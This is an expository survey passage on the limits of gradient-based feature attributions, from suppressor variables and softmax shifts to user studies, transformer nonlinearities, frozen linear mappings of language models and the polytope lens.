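Even in a purely linear model, a large coefficient need not belong to a feature that carries information about the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a two-feature example. Let s be the signal a model has to predict and d an unrelated disturbance, and suppose the features are

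x1 = s + d and x2 = d

The model x1 − x2 recovers s exactly. Its coefficients are 1 and −1, so the features look equally important, but x2 contains only noise. Subtracting x2 removes that noise from x1. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor.

The noise feature can even have the largest coefficient. If x2 recorded only a tenth of the disturbance, the model would have to multiply it by −10. More generally, *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans et al., 2017) shows that the structure of the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights. When the disturbance is equally strong in every direction, the smallest weights that recover the signal do point in the signal's direction.

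Suppressors are probably common in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who took the coefficient of age as evidence that age is linked to the disease would be wrong. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a similar case, in which the normal level of a medical marker differs between the sexes but the risk of disease does not.

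*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) examines a remedy for linear models that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. Their method replaces each coefficient with the covariance between that feature and the model's output over the data. In the example, the output is s, so x1 gets the variance of s and x2 gets zero.

Unlike the covariances, which describe the data, the coefficients describe the model. If a faulty sensor added 1 to x2 and left x1 unchanged, the prediction would fall by 1. This follows from the coefficient of x2 but not from its covariance. An engineer checking how a network reacts to such faults therefore needs the gradient. A scientist looking for causes or markers of a disease needs information about the data, which no gradient of the model can provide on its own.

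Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether explanations of image classifiers distinguish informative features from uninformative ones. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each, in three versions:

- a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which makes it a clue to the class;
- the same watermark on half of the pictures of each animal, which makes it uninformative;
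- no watermark.

The networks trained with the clue relied on it. Their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, and measured how much importance fell on the watermarked area. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while the version of the training data explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector that uses no trained network.

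The five methods do not include the plain gradient, so the result does not directly apply to it. Watermarks also affected the outputs of the networks that had never seen one, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on test pictures where half of each class had watermarks. Some importance on the watermark was therefore justified in those networks too. But a developer could not have used the maps to tell which networks had learned the shortcut.

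### A shift that the softmax removes

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number can vary with the input. For any function g(x), the logits z_c + g(x) give the same probabilities and training loss as z_c, but each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g.

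Suppose the example network's output is the logit of class A, and the logit of class B is always 0. Adding 20·x1 to both logits changes the gradient of A's logit at (2, 1) from (1, 5) to (21, 5). Feature x1 now appears about four times as important as x2, although no prediction has changed.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, without changing its output probabilities. After the change, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

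Training does not determine g even in a network that nobody has tampered with, because the loss is the same for every choice of g. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why the gradients of logits usually look sensible. They answer that a logit can also serve as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density for pictures of its class. If that density resembles the real distribution of such pictures, the logit's gradient will follow their structure.

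To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with a penalty that increases the resemblance. The gradients became more structured and more explanatory, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Reducing the resemblance had the opposite effect. A saliency map that traces a dog may therefore show what the network has learned about pictures of dogs rather than why it chose "dog" over "wolf". They give a similar warning about tests that delete pixels, and recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in a logit.

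The difference between two logits is unaffected by the shift, because (z_c + g) − (z_k + g) = z_c − z_k. In the example, its gradient is (1, 5) with or without the shift. The single logit of a two-class network with a sigmoid is already such a difference. With more than two classes, the user has to choose a class to compare with, and the explanation should name it.

*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favors the gradient of the probability, which also cancels g. It also tests the gradient of the log probability and reports few noticeable differences in the heatmaps. This is expected because at any one input the two gradients differ only by the factor 1/p. Unlike the gradient of a logit difference, neither is constant within a linear region.

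### Directions the data never take

A gradient has an entry for every feature, including features that never change on their own in reality. Suppose that in all the data for the example network x2 equals x1 − 1, as it does at (2, 1). Where both neurons are on, three formulas then give the same output for every real input:

- x1 + 5·x2 − 3, with gradient (1, 5)
- 6·x1 − 8, with gradient (6, 0)
- 6·x2 − 2, with gradient (0, 6)

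All three formulas rise by 6 when x1 and x2 rise by 1 together, which is the only kind of change in the training data. The formulas therefore fit the data equally well, so the ranking of x1 and x2 may come from the network's random starting weights.

Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, question how relevant an explanation is if it depends on inputs that never occur. Their example is a dataset that lies along two parallel lines. Two classifiers separate the classes equally well, but their gradients point in different directions between the lines, where there are no data.

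SLISE avoids artificial inputs. It searches for a linear model that passes through the explained prediction and matches the black-box predictor, within a set tolerance, on as many real data points as possible. In a test on film reviews, SLISE showed that a classifier had counted the word "bad" against a review that contained the phrase "not bad".

Real data cannot distinguish between the three formulas, though, because all of them fit perfectly. SLISE can penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients, but this sum is 6 for all three. Its optional ridge penalty on the squared coefficients would select (3, 3), which divides the effect equally. Björklund and colleagues use this penalty for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

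Whether off-data directions matter depends on how the explanation will be used. An attacker can change one pixel at a time, and a loan applicant who follows an explanation may change one entry on a form without the changes that normally accompany it. The network's output will then change according to its gradient, (1, 5), so the exact coefficients are the right ones for predicting the change. If the reader wants to know how the prediction varies among real cases, the defensible answer is the combined effect, a rise of 6 when both features rise by 1.

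### Whether people can use the coefficients

For a 28 × 28 image, the local linear model has 784 coefficients per class, and recent user studies suggest that people struggle with far fewer.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's classifications from five attributes, such as the alcohol content of a wine. Some trials included LIME or SHAP explanations. When the explanations had signs, all participants tried to judge which class had the larger total, often by looking only at the longest bars. When the explanations showed importance without a sign, participants used several strategies, including a flawed one that ignored the attributes' values. Some became confused and stopped using the explanation. Without an explanation, participants concentrated on only some of the five attributes.

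People can find the right class by adding up the signed bars, without understanding how the output would respond to a change. The task therefore tests whether they can read a contribution chart more than whether they understand the model.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed that shortcut. They showed 200 people curves of 200 points with a heatmap over the part that supposedly determined an AI's decision. The AI was simulated, and its rule was whether the marked stretch contained an added peak or an added valley, so the heatmap gave the place but not the answer. Each person had 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without. Baer and colleagues varied how far the heatmap overlapped with the correct stretch:

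| Overlap with the correct stretch | Average accuracy on test trials |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Fully correct heatmaps clearly helped participants more than heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with a perfect heatmap, many participants stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, and only 14 of 51 could name the rule afterwards, compared with 17 of 51 at 85% overlap. The heatmaps imitated attribution maps and did not come from a real network, which allowed precise control of their correctness. The results suggest that large errors in an explanation do harm, but that an exact explanation does not ensure understanding.

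A misleading explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 online participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. One group saw explanations of the classifier, another saw none, and a control group saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the picture. The control group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than the group that saw no maps. This makes Clark and colleagues' finding more worrying, because the attribution maps they tested also followed what was visually striking.

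The user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method that explains images through geometric shapes, tested whether people could recognise an object, not whether they understood the model. In each trial, participants saw only the parts of a picture that an explanation had selected, and guessed the object. Over 976 trials, the 43 participants were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on a network's last convolutional layer, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. A method that always outlined the object would score just as high, whatever parts of the picture the network had used.

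Studies of decisions made with an AI's help give mixed results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two of them. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little that readers could not see for themselves. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people given AI advice with explanations did better on average than people without help, but this comparison includes the benefit of the advice itself.

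A gradient gives the effect of a small change in the input, but none of these experiments asked people to predict that effect. People would not need to read hundreds of coefficients to do so. One coefficient gives the effect of changing one feature, and a computer can add up the effects of a combined change or find the features with the largest effect. The house-price test of the ExpO training penalty came closest to this task, because people used the coefficients to move a price towards a target.

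## Smooth activations and transformers

Language models are not piecewise linear. A transformer converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called its embedding, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Several of its operations are curved:

- The feed-forward layers use smooth activations. GELU multiplies x by the cumulative normal distribution at x, and Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x). Both look like ReLU with a rounded corner. SwiGLU multiplies the Swish of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum, so it would be curved even with ReLU in place of Swish.
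- Attention scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of vectors from those positions. The scores, the weights and the vectors all depend on the input.
- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size, such as the root mean square of its entries.

### How far the gradient holds on a curve

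A smooth network has a gradient at every input, but the gradient usually changes with any movement, however small. A bound on the error replaces exactness. If g is the gradient of f at x, and δ is a change in the input, then

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − g·δ| ≤ (M/2)·‖δ‖²

where M is the largest curvature (the size of the second derivative in any direction) on the straight line from x to x + δ. The error therefore grows at most in proportion to the curvature and the square of the step.

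Swish is most curved at x = 0, where its slope and second derivative are both 0.5. For a step of 0.1 from there, the slope predicts a rise of 0.05, but the output rises by 0.0525. For a step of 0.2, the slope predicts a rise of 0.1, but the output rises by 0.11. Doubling the step quadruples the error from 0.0025 to 0.01, and both errors are almost as large as the bound allows. At x = 2, the second derivative is only 0.05, and the same steps give errors less than a tenth as large.

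The bound also gives a substitute for the region margin. The gradient's error stays within a tolerance τ for any step up to √(2τ/M), which is 0.2 for Swish when τ is 0.01. Replacing sigmoid(x) with sigmoid(100·x) in Swish sharpens the corner, which raises the maximum curvature to 50 and reduces this distance to 0.02. As the factor of 100 grows, the function approaches ReLU, whose curvature is zero everywhere except at the corner. M is hard to compute for a whole language model, so the bound is more useful for showing how the error grows with the step than for giving its size.

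### Two meanings of "locally linear"

At x = 2, Swish returns 2·sigmoid(2) = 2·0.88 = 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid at its current value leaves a linear function with the coefficient 0.88, which reproduces the output at this input. The derivative also counts the change in the sigmoid:

sigmoid(2) + 2·sigmoid′(2) = 0.88 + 2·0.105 = 1.09

When x rises from 2 to 2.1, Swish's output rises by 0.109, as the derivative at 2 predicts. The frozen coefficient predicts a rise of 0.088. Both the derivative and the frozen coefficient can be used as the slope of a linear function that matches Swish at 2, but only the derivative measures how much the output changes with small changes in x.

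With a product of two features, the frozen coefficients depend on which factor one freezes. At (2, 3), x1·x2 equals 6. Freezing x1 gives the coefficients (0, 2), and freezing x2 gives (3, 0). Both reproduce the output exactly, but each implies that one feature has no effect. The gradient is (3, 2), and its dot product with the input is 12 instead of 6.

Freezing changes the derivative even more for normalisation. Dividing (3, 4) by its root mean square gives about (0.85, 1.13), and normalising (6, 8) gives the same result. Scaling the input by any positive factor leaves the output unchanged, so the true derivative in that direction is zero. If we freeze the divisor, the output scales with the input and the derivative is no longer zero.

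For a ReLU network without biases, the two calculations agree. The factor that freezing holds fixed, 1 or 0, is also ReLU's slope, so freezing it doesn't change the gradient. Without biases there is no intercept, so the gradient times the input equals the output. If the example network had no bias in h1, its output at (2, 1) would be 3·3 − 2·1 = 7, and its gradient (1, 5) times the input is also 7. The actual network returns 4 because of the intercept of −3.

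Replacing ReLU with Swish in the example network makes the gradient and the frozen coefficients differ again. At (2, 1) the output becomes 3.82 and the gradient (1.42, 5.13), while the frozen coefficients are (1.18, 4.10), with an intercept of −2.64. Raising x2 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.510. The gradient predicts an increase of 0.513, and the frozen coefficients predict 0.410.

### A frozen matrix for a whole language model

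Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied freezing to open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters (Qwen 3 14B). Golden left the forward computation unchanged but treated three kinds of quantity as constants when computing the gradient: the divisor in each normalisation, the nonlinear factor in each activation and the softmax weights in each attention layer. The method also requires linear layers without biases, and many open-weight models meet this requirement.

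The result is one square matrix per input token, with 3,072 rows and columns in Llama 3.2 3B. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the products gives the model's final output vector, from which it predicts the next token. In double-precision arithmetic, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³. As expected from the x1·x2 example, the ordinary gradient did not come close to reproducing the output.

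Golden then split each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix connects them, and found that a few pairs dominated. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The tokens closest to the leading output directions included "most" and "first". Those closest to the leading input directions included "bridge" and "Marin", along with others with no clear connection to the prompt. When Golden repeated the analysis layer by layer in Qwen 3 14B, words about bridges and roads became clearly readable only around layer 25.

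Golden also used the matrices to steer a model's output. Mixing a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B made the model continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture real semantic content. The evidence is three pilot examples, with no comparison to simpler steering methods.

These matrices do not measure sensitivity, mainly because a frozen matrix gives the wrong slope even for an infinitesimal change. If a token affects the prediction only by redirecting attention to other tokens, the frozen matrices leave that effect out. Golden states that the matrices are accurate only at the exact input and would be extremely different a short distance away. An earlier version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* described the models as "locally linear", while the published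 version calls them "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate.

The tiny reconstruction error is also weak evidence for the explanation. A matrix of this size has over nine million entries, but reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 equations, so infinitely many other matrices would reproduce it equally well. The products for the individual tokens add up to the output, so the frozen matrices are better understood as a way to divide it up, which makes them closer to contributions than to sensitivities.

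### True gradients in language models

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the true gradient. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's final output vector with respect to one token's embedding, and let v be a direction in the output that the user cares about. They define the token's influence as the length of vᵀJ, which is the greatest rate at which the output can change along v as the embedding changes. One backward pass gives the influence of every token in the prompt.

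The choice of v determines what the explanation is about. For the logit of a particular word, v is the list of weights that produces it. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, this choice traced the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". Like all logit gradients, these scores can include a shift that the softmax removes. Another version, Fisher Scope, avoids this problem by choosing the direction that most changes the whole distribution over next tokens. Temperature Scope follows the length of the output vector, which controls how confident the prediction is.

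Liu and colleagues tested the scores by ablating tokens on two text datasets and six models. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. Ablating a token is a large change, so the result suggests that these local scores can also help rank tokens by the effect of larger changes. However, the scores are lengths, so they have no sign and do not show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

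Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that linear approximations miss too much of how language models generate text. They combine scores based on second derivatives with two other measures of a token's importance, and report more faithful attributions than existing methods across several models. Second derivatives extend the range of a local explanation, but they are still computed at one input, and the explanation's error still grows with distance from that input.

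Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared true gradients with a measure based on attention. The measure is how much attention each token receives across a model, weighted by the size of what each attention head passes on from that token. It approximates the token's share of the gradient for a single layer with frozen attention weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, over 85 documents, its rank correlation with the size of the true gradient averaged 0.635, compared with 0.022 when the measure and the gradient came from different documents. Attention is therefore a useful but rough guide to which tokens the output is sensitive to. Freezing accounts for only part of the mismatch, because the measure also ignores how layers build on one another.

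Maiorca and colleagues also found that different models are sensitive to much the same tokens. Across 16 models from six families, each model's profile of gradient sizes correlated at 0.772 with the consensus of the others. A list of the most influential tokens may therefore reveal more about the text than about how the models differ.

They prove that two models with nearly the same next-token probabilities must have similar gradients, provided both are smooth enough. The smoothness condition excludes the ripples that let a surrogate match a network's outputs but not its slopes. In one dimension, if two functions differ by at most ε everywhere and the curvature of their difference is at most M, their slopes differ by at most √(2·ε·M). The ripple 0.01·sin(1000·x1) has a curvature of up to 10,000, so this limit is about 14, too high to be useful. If the curvature were at most 1, the limit would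 be about 0.14.

### Small changes to a token

Tokens cannot change by small amounts, as pixel values can. The vocabulary is a fixed list with one embedding per token, so nearly all the points around an embedding correspond to no text. Golden therefore plays down the failure of the frozen matrices at nearby points, arguing that there is no obvious need to explore embeddings that represent no word. The true gradient is limited for the same reason, since it describes the effect of small changes to an embedding.

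The smallest change a user can make to a text is to replace, insert or delete a token. When one token replaces another, the input moves from the old embedding to the new one, and the gradient g estimates the effect as g·(new − old). The user cannot shrink this step to reduce the error. Suppose a model's output were the Swish of a one-number embedding, and a user replaced a token whose embedding is 2 with one whose embedding is −1. The output would fall from 1.76 to −0.27, but the gradient predicts an output of −1.51 and the frozen coefficient predicts −0.88, both far too low.

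Running the model on the edited text gives the exact effect of one replacement. The gradient is more useful for choosing which replacements to try, because one backward pass gives a rough estimate of the effect of putting each word in the vocabulary at each position.

### Linear regions as units of meaning

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes using linear regions to understand a network's internal representations, whereas the work above explains outputs in terms of inputs. Researchers often interpret a network through single neurons or through directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But one neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles. The effect of a direction also depends on the size of the activations. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture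 of a cougar, without changing their direction, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

A direction always has the same effect within one linear region, but its effect can change between regions. In the example network, scaling (2, 1) down to (0.6, 0.3) keeps its direction but switches off h1, and the output changes from 4 to −0.6. There are far too many regions to study individually, so Black and colleagues suggest treating a group of neighbouring regions with similar linear maps as the basic unit of meaning.

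They tested three predictions on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on small GPT-2 language models. The first was that small regions of a layer's activation space each have a single meaning. When they clustered the activations, most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. Clustering only the on/off patterns also grouped similar examples. However, most directions found by a standard method in the same layers also had a single meaning, which weakens the case for replacing directions with regions. Because GPT-2 uses GELU, its on/off patterns do not mark true linear regions.

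The next prediction was that boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This held in the trained classifier but not in an untrained one. The difference was statistically clear but small, and it grew towards the output.

Black and colleagues also expected the predicted class to change where scaling an activation crosses many boundaries. Instead, the boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and zero, while many class changes happened at large scales, where boundaries were sparse. The dense zone appeared even along random directions, so it probably has little to do with meaning. They are not sure whether the gains justify giving up globally valid directions.

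They left open how to handle smooth activations and attention, and theoretical work in 2026 addresses both. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) replaces each smooth activation with a small ReLU network, accurate enough to preserve the model's prediction on every example in a chosen dataset. The modified model has linear regions, and the method attaches concepts to them. Preserving these predictions does not preserve the gradients. For example, approximating Swish by straight segments 0.04 wide keeps the output within 0.0001, but the slope can be off by 0.01.

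*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) studies attention in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring position. If the other positions are fixed, the scores are linear in the current position's vector, so flat boundaries separate the areas where different positions score highest, much as in a maxout neuron. The paper derives upper and lower bounds on the number of linear regions such a transformer can have. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) obtains region counts by showing that transformers can approximate maxout networks. These are limits on what an architecture can represent, and trained ReLU networks had far fewer regions than the corresponding maximum.
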